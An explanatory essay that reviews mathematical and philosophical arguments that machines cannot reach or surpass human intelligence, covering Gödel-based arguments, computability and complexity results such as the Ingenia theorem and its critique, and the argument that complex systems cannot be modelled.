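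Human error is a further problem. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be *inconsistent* machines, to which Gödel's theorem does not apply. Lucas answered that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them, and that a machine which corrected its mistakes would still have a Gödel sentence. This is a fair reply, but it means he is comparing the machine with an idealised person whose mistakes no longer count, whereas a superintelligence has to outperform real people. Chalmers doesn't rely on human error, since that would suggest that people can recognise some truths of arithmetic only because their reasoning is unsound, which he finds implausible.

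An AI also does not have to be a single, fixed formal system. A language model does not derive its answers from axioms, and it sometimes contradicts itself, so its answers do not form a consistent system. Further training changes it, and it can consult other programs or learn from experiments. Gödel's theorem limits what a system can prove from its own axioms and rules. Chalmers notes that a system can, without contradiction, learn from outside evidence that it is consistent.

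Lucas considered a machine that provisionally adopts unproved statements and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. He objected that if the machine does this by definite rules, Gödel's method applies to those rules too. A neural network follows definite rules at the level of its arithmetic. But the argument has the same gap as before, because it requires a person to know that this vast set of rules is consistent.

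### Penrose's version

Roger Penrose tried to close the gap in his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*. He first argued that if people could know a system to be sound, meaning that it proves only truths, then that system cannot capture human mathematical reasoning. Chalmers agrees, but says that human reasoning might be a sound system whose soundness people cannot establish. Penrose thought that people could establish it by checking each axiom and rule. Chalmers replies that logicians can in principle turn any program that accepts or rejects statements into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the program. If the program simulated a whole brain, nobody could check them.

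Penrose's second argument doesn't require anyone to inspect the system. In Chalmers's simplified version it runs roughly like this:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound. So, on this supposition, F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F".
3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true.
4. F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
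5. But I have just worked out that the sentence is true, using only my own reasoning and the supposition that I am F, which is all that F′ contains.
6. This is a contradiction, so F does not capture my reasoning.

Chalmers found this much harder to answer, and he eventually blamed the claim "I know that my reasoning is sound". Any reasoner that is certain of its own consistency and knows some basic facts about how its beliefs work can construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "I do not believe S". It can work out that believing S would make it inconsistent, so it concludes that it does not believe S. But that conclusion is equivalent to S, so it now believes S and has contradicted itself. This happens whether or not the reasoner is a computer, so Penrose's contradiction gives little reason to reject the assumption that it is one.

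Penrose (1996) replied that the reasoner needs to trust itself only when it claims that a particular computation will never stop. The sentence S is not such a claim, so Chalmers's contradiction does not arise. He gave the example of a system that correctly answers every question about whether a computation stops and can consistently trust its own answers.

The example shows that this limited self-trust is coherent, but not that people have it, because the system in the example has a power that no computer and, as far as anyone knows, no person has. Penrose also says that the "I" in his argument is an idealised human mathematician. As with Lucas's argument, a machine could fall short of this ideal and still surpass every mathematician who has ever lived.

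Penrose proposed that the brain relies on physical processes no computer can simulate, involving quantum gravity in microtubules (tiny tubes inside cells). Even if he is right, engineers could build machines that use the same processes, as Chalmers pointed out, and deep learning on ordinary chips would fail only at tasks that require them. Penrose's main candidate for such a task was mathematical understanding, but AI systems running on ordinary chips have since proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

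### The halting problem

Looking back on his argument, Lucas (2003) wrote in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* that he could have based it on a theorem of Turing's, which is easier to prove and applies directly to computers. Turing proved that no program can solve the **halting problem**, which is to decide correctly, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

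To see why, suppose that a program H could. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program P and does the following:

- If H predicts that P would stop when given its own text as input, D runs for ever.
- If H predicts that P would run for ever, D stops.

When D is given its own text as input, it runs for ever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run for ever. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

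The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs. It leaves open how many programs a good method can handle. A software engineer usually wants to know about one particular program, which was probably not designed to defeat the method. People have no general method either. For example, a few lines of code can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop on finding one. Whether this program ever stops depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and which no mathematician settled in the next 250 years.

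So a machine could be far better than any human at telling which programs stop, even though it could not be perfect. Other mathematical limits that apply equally to humans and machines do not stop machines from surpassing humans either, just as the speed of light does not stop a jet from being faster than a bicycle. To rule out superintelligence, a theorem would have to limit machines more than people, as Lucas and Penrose tried to show Gödel's theorem does.

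These limits still matter for AI safety. Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what programs do, such as whether a program ever gives a certain output. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) concludes from theorems of this type that nobody can have a 100% guarantee of an AI system's security. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants proof that a powerful AI is safe, but it does not make the AI less powerful.

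### Must language models make false statements?

Researchers call a language model's fluent but false answer a **hallucination**. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) try to prove that no training method can eliminate hallucination. They assume that a model is a computable function that gives an output for every input, that it learns only from examples of questions paired with correct answers, and that each question has exactly one correct answer. They also allow *any* computable rule to determine which answers are correct.

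The proof resembles Turing's. It starts with two numbered lists, one of all the models at every stage of their training and one of all possible questions. It then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. A small change to the construction makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions.

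If question 5 is "What is the capital of France?" and model 5 answers "Paris", the construction declares some other answer correct. It proves that no model can learn every conceivable rule for correct answers. It doesn't show that models must get facts about the actual world wrong, because the rule in the proof is made only to contradict the models. People often draw that conclusion anyway, as do Xu and colleagues, on the grounds that their formal world is part of the real one. The same construction would work against any person whose brain is computable.

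Xu and colleagues also note that their main theorem does not cover a model that can use a database or other outside tools, and that a model that always outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates.

A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still rarely give a wrong answer. Suppose question number *n* comes up with probability 1/2ⁿ, and a model gets the first thirty questions right and all the others wrong. It gives a wrong answer less than once in a billion times. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) proved in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero. Their result is compatible with the theorem of Xu and colleagues. It doesn't show that anyone could collect enough data, but it does mean that when a real model hallucinates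 too often, the cause is its data or its algorithm.

Turing's theorem implies that a program that has to answer yes or no to every question about halting will make mistakes. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, asks what changes if the program may also decline to answer. Some statements of arithmetic are provable from the usual axioms, some are refutable, and some are neither. Imamura shows that no program that always finishes can answer yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one. But a program could search for a proof or a refutation, and answer "I don't know" if it runs out of time before finding one. It would never give a wrong answer, and with more time it would answer more questions. The theorem doesn't rule out such a program answering more of them than people can.

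This limit does not apply to some branches of mathematics. For example, an algorithm can correctly answer every question in arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. Xu and colleagues still class this arithmetic as prone to hallucination, because the time required for statements of length n grows at least as fast as 2^(2^(cn)), where c is a positive constant. This makes the problem intractable for people too.

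Two other results depend on different assumptions. In *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, Karpowicz (2025) treats the parts of a network as bidders competing to influence the answer. He proves that when they compete over a fact they all hold, no way of combining them can have four desirable properties at once, including truthfulness and confidence no greater than the parts justify. Despite the title, he says this does not prove that every model or query must fail. An overconfident answer can also still be correct.

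Karpowicz also describes a theorem by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala that is more relevant to everyday errors. It applies to calibrated models, roughly those whose stated probabilities match how often things are true. Such models must hallucinate at a rate at least as high as the share of facts that appeared exactly once in their training data. This is a good reason to expect a model that answers from memory to make errors about obscure facts, but it does not show that a system must make those errors if it can look the facts up or decline to answer.

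*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) applies incompleteness directly to language models and argues that adding a program to check their answers only moves the blind spots. It accepts that humans, as finite reasoners, have the same formal limit.

### Is general intelligence a meaningful goal?

A different kind of objection is that "general intelligence" has no absolute meaning. In Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, whether an agent A counts as AGI depends on four other things:

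$$\mathrm{AGI}(A \mid \mathcal{T}, \mu, \Pi, B)$$

Here 𝒯 is a family of tasks, μ gives the probability of each task, Π measures performance, and B is a budget of time, computing and other resources. Majumdar shows that the same agent can count as AGI under one choice of μ and fail under another. The proof uses one task that the agent does well and one that it does badly. The agent counts as AGI in a world that contains only the first task, but not in a world that contains only the second.

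Majumdar writes that, by another theorem, "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can stop an agent from being AGI, but the proof needs a change larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. For example, if the definition lets an agent fail 5% of its tasks, replacing 6% of them with tasks it cannot do disqualifies it, but replacing 1% might not.

These results are a good reason for claims about AI to specify which tasks they cover. Majumdar goes further and calls predictions of when AGI will arrive "category errors" if they don't specify the tasks. But many claims about AI do, at least roughly. Hendrycks and colleagues name ten abilities and a test for each, and Bostrom's definition refers to domains that people are interested in. The claim "This machine beats the best human experts at every kind of scientific research" is also relative to a set of tasks, and it could still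 be true.

Human intelligence is relative in the same way, as Majumdar notes, because people are adapted to a narrow range of tasks and fail at many that are trivial for machines. Similarly, the "no free lunch" theorems show that every learning method, including human learning, performs equally well when averaged over all conceivable problems, with each equally likely. People learn well in practice because the problems they face have patterns, which a machine could also exploit.

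Majumdar's last main result is that no program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether it is AGI. He concludes that an AI cannot reliably improve itself if each step depends on certifying that the next version is AGI. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which covers programs that may run forever, whereas Majumdar's agents have to stay within a budget. If the list of tasks were finite, an evaluator could run the agent on all of them. Even if the theorem holds as stated, an AI does not need to certify each new version to improve itself. It could test each one on fresh problems and keep those that score better, which is how human developers already choose between models.

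## The argument that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that training a machine to behave like a human is a solvable problem, but that every known method takes longer than anyone could wait. This differs from the halting problem, which no program can solve, however long it runs. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so they agree that a machine could reproduce it in principle. But they argue that engineers can't do this with realistic resources, and they offer a mathematical proof.

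### Problems that take too long

Computer scientists compare methods by how the number of steps grows with n, the size of the input. Growth is **polynomial** if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³. It is **exponential** if the number grows like 2ⁿ, which doubles each time n goes up by one. The times below are for a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers.

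| n | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 125,000 | about 10¹⁵ | a thousandth of a second |
| 100 | 1 million | about 10³⁰ | 40,000 years |
| 200 | 8 million | about 10⁶⁰ | 5 × 10³⁴ years |

In the usual technical sense, a problem is tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time.

Some problems have answers that are easy to check but apparently hard to find. Suppose you want to colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring territories match. You can quickly check every border on a finished map, but finding a colouring may mean trying an enormous number of combinations. The class **NP** consists of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is **NP-hard** if a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives map colouring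 and touring a subway network as examples, and explains that a fast method for either would also solve the other.

Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem or proved that none exists. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, where P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

Researchers show that a problem is hard by **reduction**, which means translating another problem into it. For example, 3-SAT is a standard problem in logic. It consists of a list of conditions, each joining at most three simple statements with "or", and the task is to find out whether all the conditions can be true together. Any map translates into such a list:

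- For each territory, write "it is red or it is green or it is blue".
- For each pair of neighbours and each colour, write a condition such as "France is not red or Spain is not red".

The conditions can all be true together exactly when the map has a three-colouring. So a fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for colouring maps, and if colouring maps is intractable, 3-SAT must be intractable too.

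NP-hardness describes only the worst case, as Halfspace's *NP-hard does not mean easy* (2023) stresses, and the inputs that arise in practice may be much easier. For example, a map whose territories lie in a single row can be coloured with two alternating colours, however long the row is.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under better conditions than any real laboratory offers. Ingenia can draw examples of human behaviour, each of which pairs a situation, s, with something a human might do in it, b. The examples contain no errors or irrelevant details. Ingenia may use any machine-learning method, including those not yet invented. Ingenia's task, which the paper calls **AI-by-Learning**, is to find a program that behaves approximately like a human.

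To make this precise, the paper encodes each situation as a string of n bits and each behaviour as a string of fixed length. The examples come from a probability distribution 𝒟. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a human might show in situation s. Ingenia has room for a program of length K at most. The method succeeds if, with probability at least δ(n), it finds a program A within that limit for which

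$$p_A - \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} \;\ge\; \epsilon(n)$$

Here p_A is the probability that A does something human-like in a situation drawn at random from 𝒟. The fraction is the probability that it would do so if it picked behaviours at random. Both δ(n) and ε(n) only have to be "non-negligible", which means they stay above 1/nᵈ for large n, for some fixed d.

This is a very low bar. Suppose 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, so that random choice succeeds 1% of the time. With n = 100 and both quantities set at 1/n², the program needs to succeed 1.01% of the time, and the method needs to find such a program only once in 10,000 attempts. Van Rooij and colleagues set the bar this low deliberately, reasoning that if even this task is intractable, building human-like AI from real, messy data must be at least as hard.

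### From a learning method to a contradiction

The proof uses an artificial problem called **Perfect-vs-Chance**. You can draw samples (x, y) from a distribution, where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. You also have a number k and a promise that one of two things is true:

1. Some efficient program of size at most k predicts y from x perfectly.
2. No program of size at most k, however slow, predicts y correctly with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. For large n this is almost exactly a coin flip.

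The problem is to decide which of the two cases is true. A proof that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara published in 2022 implies that this is intractable, even though the two cases could hardly be further apart. A perfect program may exist but be too hard to find, and until you find it, the data can look like noise.

Van Rooij and colleagues then suppose that some method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time, and use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

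1. Treat each x as a "situation" and each y as the "behaviour" that goes with it. There are two possible behaviours, so chance level is 1/2. Set the size limit K equal to k.
2. Run M on samples from the distribution. It returns a program A.
3. Test A on fresh samples and count how often it is right.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
5. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

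In the first case, M has a non-negligible probability of finding a good program on each run, so it will almost certainly find one if it is run enough times. If M succeeds only once in 100 runs, the probability that 1,000 runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000. In the second case, no program of the permitted size can do noticeably better than chance, so M cannot return one that does, and a large enough test will reveal this. The whole procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance in polynomial time. But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so M cannot exist. The paper calls this result the **Ingenia Theorem**.

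The intractability argument assumes that no fast randomised method solves NP-hard problems, which complexity theorists write as NP ⊄ BPP. The proof by contradiction needs this assumption because its procedure is randomised and could give a wrong answer with some small probability. The assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Most experts believe both, but nobody has proved either.

### What the theorem would mean for AI

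Any existing AI system came from a procedure that finished in a reasonable time, so it cannot have solved an intractable problem. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore conclude that today's systems are "decoys" that do not meet even the theorem's low standard for approximating human behaviour. If an AI seems very human-like, they say, its testers have not been critical enough. They apply the conclusion to broad abilities such as language and reasoning as well as to whole minds. They also reject building the abilities separately and then joining them, because if both steps were fast, the whole task would be fast, contradicting the theorem.

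Van Rooij and Guest, two of the same researchers, went further in 2026, claiming in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. If the number of steps required really grew like 2ⁿ, they would not be exaggerating. The sun has about five billion years left, and a computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second could not finish 2ⁿ steps in that time once n passed about 117. A string of 117 bits holds about 15 characters of text, and describing most human situations takes far more.

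But such a low requirement makes the conclusion hard to reconcile with the systems people already use. Almost no random string of 100 letters is a sensible English sentence, so a program that replied at random would almost never say anything a human might say. Language models routinely give replies a human might give, even after reading thousands of words. Van Rooij and Guest allow in a footnote that AI may mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks", and say that the theorem rules out human-level performance across all domains. But ordinary conversation is not a narrow task, and the formula requires only slightly better performance than chance.

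The theorem is also about *resembling* humans, and AlphaZero surpassed them at chess without imitating them. So even a correct proof that imitation is intractable would leave other routes open, such as reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check.

### One symbol for two distributions

The proof itself has a gap, which the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy identified within months in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). He argues that the symbol 𝒟 changes meaning partway through the proof. When the original paper introduces Dr. Ingenia, 𝒟 is the distribution of human behaviour. In the reduction, 𝒟 is whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies, provided a computer can sample from it in polynomial time. The appendix therefore requires a method that learns "regardless of the distribution".

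Suppose an engineer has a method that learns human behaviour quickly and fails on most other data. Step 2 of the reduction feeds it samples from an artificial puzzle. If the method fails on these, it does not help solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there is no contradiction. The theorem therefore shows only that no fast method can learn *every* such distribution. Guerzhoy points out that computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are too hard to learn from examples.

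Guerzhoy also shows that the argument proves too much. The mathematics stays the same if you replace "human behaviour" with "labels of ImageNet photographs", ImageNet being a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof would then show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, but neural networks have done it since 2012. To answer the possible objection that the networks got lucky with a problem that really is intractable, he gives an easier example, learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale. The same proof would rule this out, even though it is obviously tractable.

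Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. A person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the scenes a person sees have the regular structure of natural images. Guerzhoy compares the mistake of ignoring this structure to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because the general problem, SAT, is NP-hard. If every condition in the puzzle joins only two statements, a computer can solve it in polynomial time.

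This also undermines the claim that, because Ingenia works under ideal conditions, the theorem sets a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task. Perfect data makes the task easier, but requiring a method that works on any distribution may make it much harder, and van Rooij and colleagues do not show that the first effect outweighs the second.

Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site on language studies, summarises a talk in which van Rooij presented the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That is true, and the theorem therefore applies quite generally across methods, but it depends on an important assumption about the data.

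### Why learning works at all

No single method can learn everything. Suppose the inputs are strings of three bits, so there are eight of them, and a learner has seen the correct yes-or-no answer for seven. Two rules fit those answers, one that gives "yes" for the eighth input and one that gives "no". If every rule is equally likely, the data favour neither, and any guess about the eighth input is right half the time. The same reasoning applies to longer strings and is the basis of the no-free-lunch theorems. In one version, proved in lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, every learning algorithm fails on at least one distribution.

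Learning works in practice because learners prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well, a tendency called **inductive bias**. For example, convolutional networks, the type that first did well on ImageNet, apply the same small filters at every position in an image, so a network that learns to detect an ear in one corner can detect one anywhere. This bias suits photographs, where objects can appear in any position, but would be useless for data in which each position had an unrelated meaning.

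Hirahara's result adds a difficulty separate from the shortage of information in the three-bit example. Even when the data are enough to identify a good program, searching for it takes too long. If a perfect program of size k exists, a learner with unlimited time could find a good one from a number of examples roughly proportional to k, by trying every program up to that size and keeping one that fits. An inductive bias can help here too, by directing the search towards the right programs early on.

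A proof that human behaviour is intractable to learn would have to show that no usable bias makes it easy to learn. Guerzhoy allows that people may never find a bias good enough for AGI. He claims only that nobody has proved mathematically that they won't. He also says he has not proved that human behaviour is tractable to learn, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable.

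### Could human behaviour contain something unlearnable?

The most promising way to repair the proof is to look for hard problems inside human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues note that a person with pen and paper can in principle compute anything a computer can. As far as anyone knows, some of these computations can't be learned from their results alone. For instance, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that past examples don't help predict the output for a new input. If people carry out such procedures, the distribution of human behaviour may contain the hard problems that the proof requires.

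Guerzhoy replies that people have little working memory, so they would have to write down the intermediate steps, and a learner that sees those steps has a much easier task. Removing the steps from the data makes the problem hard for an uninteresting reason, just as a coded message is hard to predict without the secret key. Guerzhoy also argues that people probably do not execute *arbitrary* algorithms. They mostly use ones that somebody has described, and a learner that has read the description or the computer code does not need to work out the procedure from examples.

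This seems right for hash functions, since a language model with access to a computer can run one. It is less clear for skills that nobody knows how to write down, such as judging whether a friend is upset. Guerzhoy acknowledges that no existing code generates human-like behaviour in general. But there is no evidence that judging a friend's mood resembles a cryptographic puzzle. Children learn to do it, so the human brain, at least, has a bias that makes the skill learnable.

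Van Rooij, who helped prove the theorem, has partly addressed the objection. In a social media post that Guerzhoy cites, van Rooij treats it as significant that the proof covers only distributions a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction still allows hash functions and much else that no human would produce. The 2026 paper by van Rooij and Guest relies on the theorem without discussing his objection, although the journal that published the theorem has since published his reply too.

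### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

If someone does repair the proof and learning human behaviour turns out to be NP-hard, the time it takes would grow faster than any polynomial, assuming P ≠ NP, but it might still grow much more slowly than 2ⁿ. To get from "NP-hard" to "exponential", researchers have usually relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. This is the conjecture that in the worst case 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(an) steps, for some constant a greater than zero.

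In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the exponential time hypothesis with algorithms that solve 3-SAT in sub-exponential time, where the exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that both companies verified their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Hundreds of studies had relied on the hypothesis, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that the new algorithms still take longer than polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open.

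Sub-exponential growth can be far slower than exponential growth. For n = 900, a method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10²⁷¹ steps. A method that takes 2^√n steps needs only 2³⁰, or about 10⁹, which a fast supercomputer would finish in a billionth of a second. The 2^√n method is only an illustration, and the new 3-SAT algorithms do not run in that time. Sub-exponential growth can also be much steeper. With 2^(n/log₂ n) steps, the same computer would need about 130 years for n = 900. Even 2^√n steps eventually become impractical, since n = 10,000 requires 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which would take 40,000 years.

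The refutation also does not automatically make learning faster. To use a 3-SAT algorithm on a learning problem, you must first translate the problem into 3-SAT, which can make it much longer. If n bits turned into n² variables, an algorithm that takes 2^√N steps for N variables would again take 2ⁿ steps.

The Ingenia Theorem still holds for arbitrary distributions, because it never depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But claiming that the sun will die out before a computer could learn human-like intelligence from data requires an estimate of how much computation that would take, and NP-hardness does not provide one. Even proof that the worst case takes exponential time would not show how hard the typical case is. In an interview quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, the MIT computer scientist Ryan Williams says that people solve SAT "all the time in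 practice", and engineers use it to verify designs, although the worst case remains very slow. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) observes that AI and other advances already provide most of the practical benefits that P = NP would bring, while the formal question remains open.

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) has since questioned even the assumption that P ≠ NP. If humans are physical systems that arose through a physical process, he argues, then anyone who thinks that producing human-level language users is intractable unless P = NP has to believe either that P = NP or that an exponentially unlikely accident produced them on Earth. He finds it more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe in the accident.

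A defender of the Ingenia Theorem can avoid this choice, because evolution did not learn from examples of human behaviour and may have solved an easier problem. But then the theorem applies only to imitation, and engineers could also look for an easier problem.

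## The argument that minds are too complex to model

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that thinking is a form of computation, and argue that finding the right program would take too long. Jobst Landgrebe, a doctor and biochemist who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith go further. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons, so faster computers would make no difference. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the argument and answer their opponents. It runs roughly as follows:

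1. Computers execute algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. If nobody can construct an adequate model of a system, no amount of computing will reproduce its behaviour.
3. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
4. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
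5. So no computer program can reproduce human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, and unlike Penrose they do not suppose that the brain uses some special physical process. They think it is too complex, in a technical sense, for anyone to write down how it behaves. They contrast complex systems with "logic systems" such as clocks, whose behaviour engineers can predict from explicit equations. Simon (2023), in a review of the book, lists the features that it attributes to complex systems:

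- Their parts and boundaries change over time.
- Different kinds of parts interact in different ways.
- Several of the basic physical forces act on them at once.
- They are non-ergodic.
- An outside source of energy keeps them from settling into equilibrium.
- Their interface with their surroundings keeps changing.
- They are chaotic, so small differences at the start grow into large ones.

The weather and the stock market are complex systems, and so is human conversation, because each remark changes the context for the next. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019) argues that no mathematical model of human dialogue is possible, and that AGI is therefore impossible.

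### Ergodic and non-ergodic processes

The 2026 paper puts most weight on ergodicity. A process X is **ergodic** if its average along one endless history equals its average over all possible histories:

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T X(t)\,dt = E[X]$$

Tossing a fair coin is ergodic because half the tosses come up heads whether one person tosses it forever or a huge crowd toss once each. In a **non-ergodic** process, the average for one person over time can differ from the average across a crowd, so data about the crowd can be misleading about any one member.

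Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem In Economics*, describes a gamble in which a coin toss either raises your wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40%. In other words, each round multiplies your wealth by 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, which suggests growth of 5% a round. But a player who gets equal numbers of heads and tails ends up with a typical factor per round of

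$$\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} = \sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$$

which is a loss of about 5%.

Suppose you start with $100 and play twice. You are equally likely to end up with $225, $90, $90 or $36. The average is $110.25, but three of the four outcomes leave you poorer. After 100 rounds the average is about $13,000 because a few players win enormous amounts, but the median player has about 50 cents and only about one player in seven is ahead.

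This process is non-ergodic, but anyone can model it with one line of arithmetic. Peters wanted to show how to handle such processes, and he does so by studying the growth rate of wealth, measured as the change in its logarithm, instead of wealth itself. The growth rate is ergodic: it averages about −0.05 a round, both for one player over a long time and across a crowd. The Tinbergen Institute's *Views of fellows Peter Wakker and Tong Wang on the ergodicity problem* (2020) reports that economists have attacked his wider claims about their field, but the arithmetic of the gamble is easy to check.

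So a process can be non-ergodic and still be easy to predict. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge this and say that their example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack its regularity. But then the gamble gives no reason to think that minds are impossible to model. The argument has to rely on the claim that human behaviour has too few recurring patterns.

### Training data and the situations met in use

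Landgrebe and Smith apply the idea to machine learning through the quantity that training minimises, the average loss on n examples:

$$\hat{R}_n(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here f is the network, x an input, y the correct output and ℓ the loss. Developers hope that a low average loss on the training examples means a low average loss on new cases. Statistical theory supports this if the new cases come from the same probability distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith say this condition is never met for human intelligence, because people and their surroundings keep producing new kinds of situations. If so, a low average loss on the training examples guarantees nothing about performance in use.

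Self-driving cars illustrate the problem. Saba (2022), in a review also called *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, points out that once many are on the road, their collective behaviour may change the traffic they were trained to handle. Training them on more data from before the change would not prepare them for the new traffic.

This is a real difficulty, but it is separate from ergodicity. If someone picks one of two coins at random, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, and tosses it forever, the average over all possible histories is 50% heads. Each single history averages either 90% or 10%, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet the coin never changes, and anyone who watches a hundred tosses will know which one it is. Landgrebe and Smith therefore have to show directly that human situations change too much for a machine to learn, because showing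 that those situations are non-ergodic is not enough. The main reviews of the book do not make this point.

The lack of a guarantee also doesn't imply failure. A doctor who trained in one hospital has no mathematical guarantee of doing well in another, but usually does, because much of what matters is the same in both.

Some learning theory doesn't assume a fixed distribution. In *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, Hanneke (2017) allows inputs from any random process, including non-ergodic ones, and asks whether a learner's average error can approach zero as its training data grow. He compares learners that stop changing after training with learners that keep adjusting to new inputs without being told the right answers. He proves that one method of the adjusting kind succeeds on every process where any such method could, but that no single method that stops changing after training can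 do the same.

This supports part of Landgrebe and Smith's case, since developers normally freeze a language model's weights after training. It also shows that learning does not require ergodic data. But Hanneke assumes that the correct answer to a given input never changes, and he proves that no test can reliably determine whether a process allows learning. His theorem therefore doesn't show that human situations are learnable.

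### Universal approximation

One reply to Landgrebe and Smith starts from what neural networks can represent. In the late 1980s George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved versions of the **universal approximation theorem**. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any margin of error ε. If a network with a single layer of units between input and output has enough of those units, some choice of its weights A, b and C gives

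$$\big|\,f(x) - C\,\sigma(Ax + b)\,\big| < \varepsilon$$

for every input x in the set, where σ is the simple function that each unit applies. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, then some network can come as close to it as anyone likes.

Landgrebe and Smith accept the theorem and agree that what networks can represent is not the bottleneck. They correctly object that it proves only that suitable weights *exist*, not that training on a finite amount of data will find them. Hirahara's result on learning points to a similar problem, since a perfect program can exist and still be too hard to find. Evidence that training finds good weights has to come from trained networks.

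They also object that the theorem covers a fixed function on a bounded set of inputs, whereas the right response to a real-life situation keeps changing. But a response that changes over time can be a fixed function of a larger input. The correct answer to "Who is the prime minister?" changes, but a system that reads the day's news before answering can follow the same rule every year. This is analysis rather than a published reply, and it is limited because the news may describe something too unfamiliar for the system to interpret.

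### The Church–Turing–Deutsch principle

Another reply comes from physics. In 1985 David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system, an idea now called the **Church–Turing–Deutsch principle**. Ordinary computers cannot strictly do this for quantum systems, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. If the principle is true and the brain is a finite physical system, a computer could in theory simulate a brain. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous review of the book, cites the principle as a reason to think the question is still open.

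Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture, and that even if it is true, a simulation needs equations and starting conditions. In quantum mechanics the state ψ of an isolated system changes according to

$$\psi(t) = e^{-iHt/\hbar}\,\psi(0)$$

where H, the Hamiltonian, describes the energy of the system, including how its parts interact. To use the formula for a brain, someone would have to know H and the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles, along with the surroundings that the brain constantly exchanges energy and information with. Nobody can measure all that.

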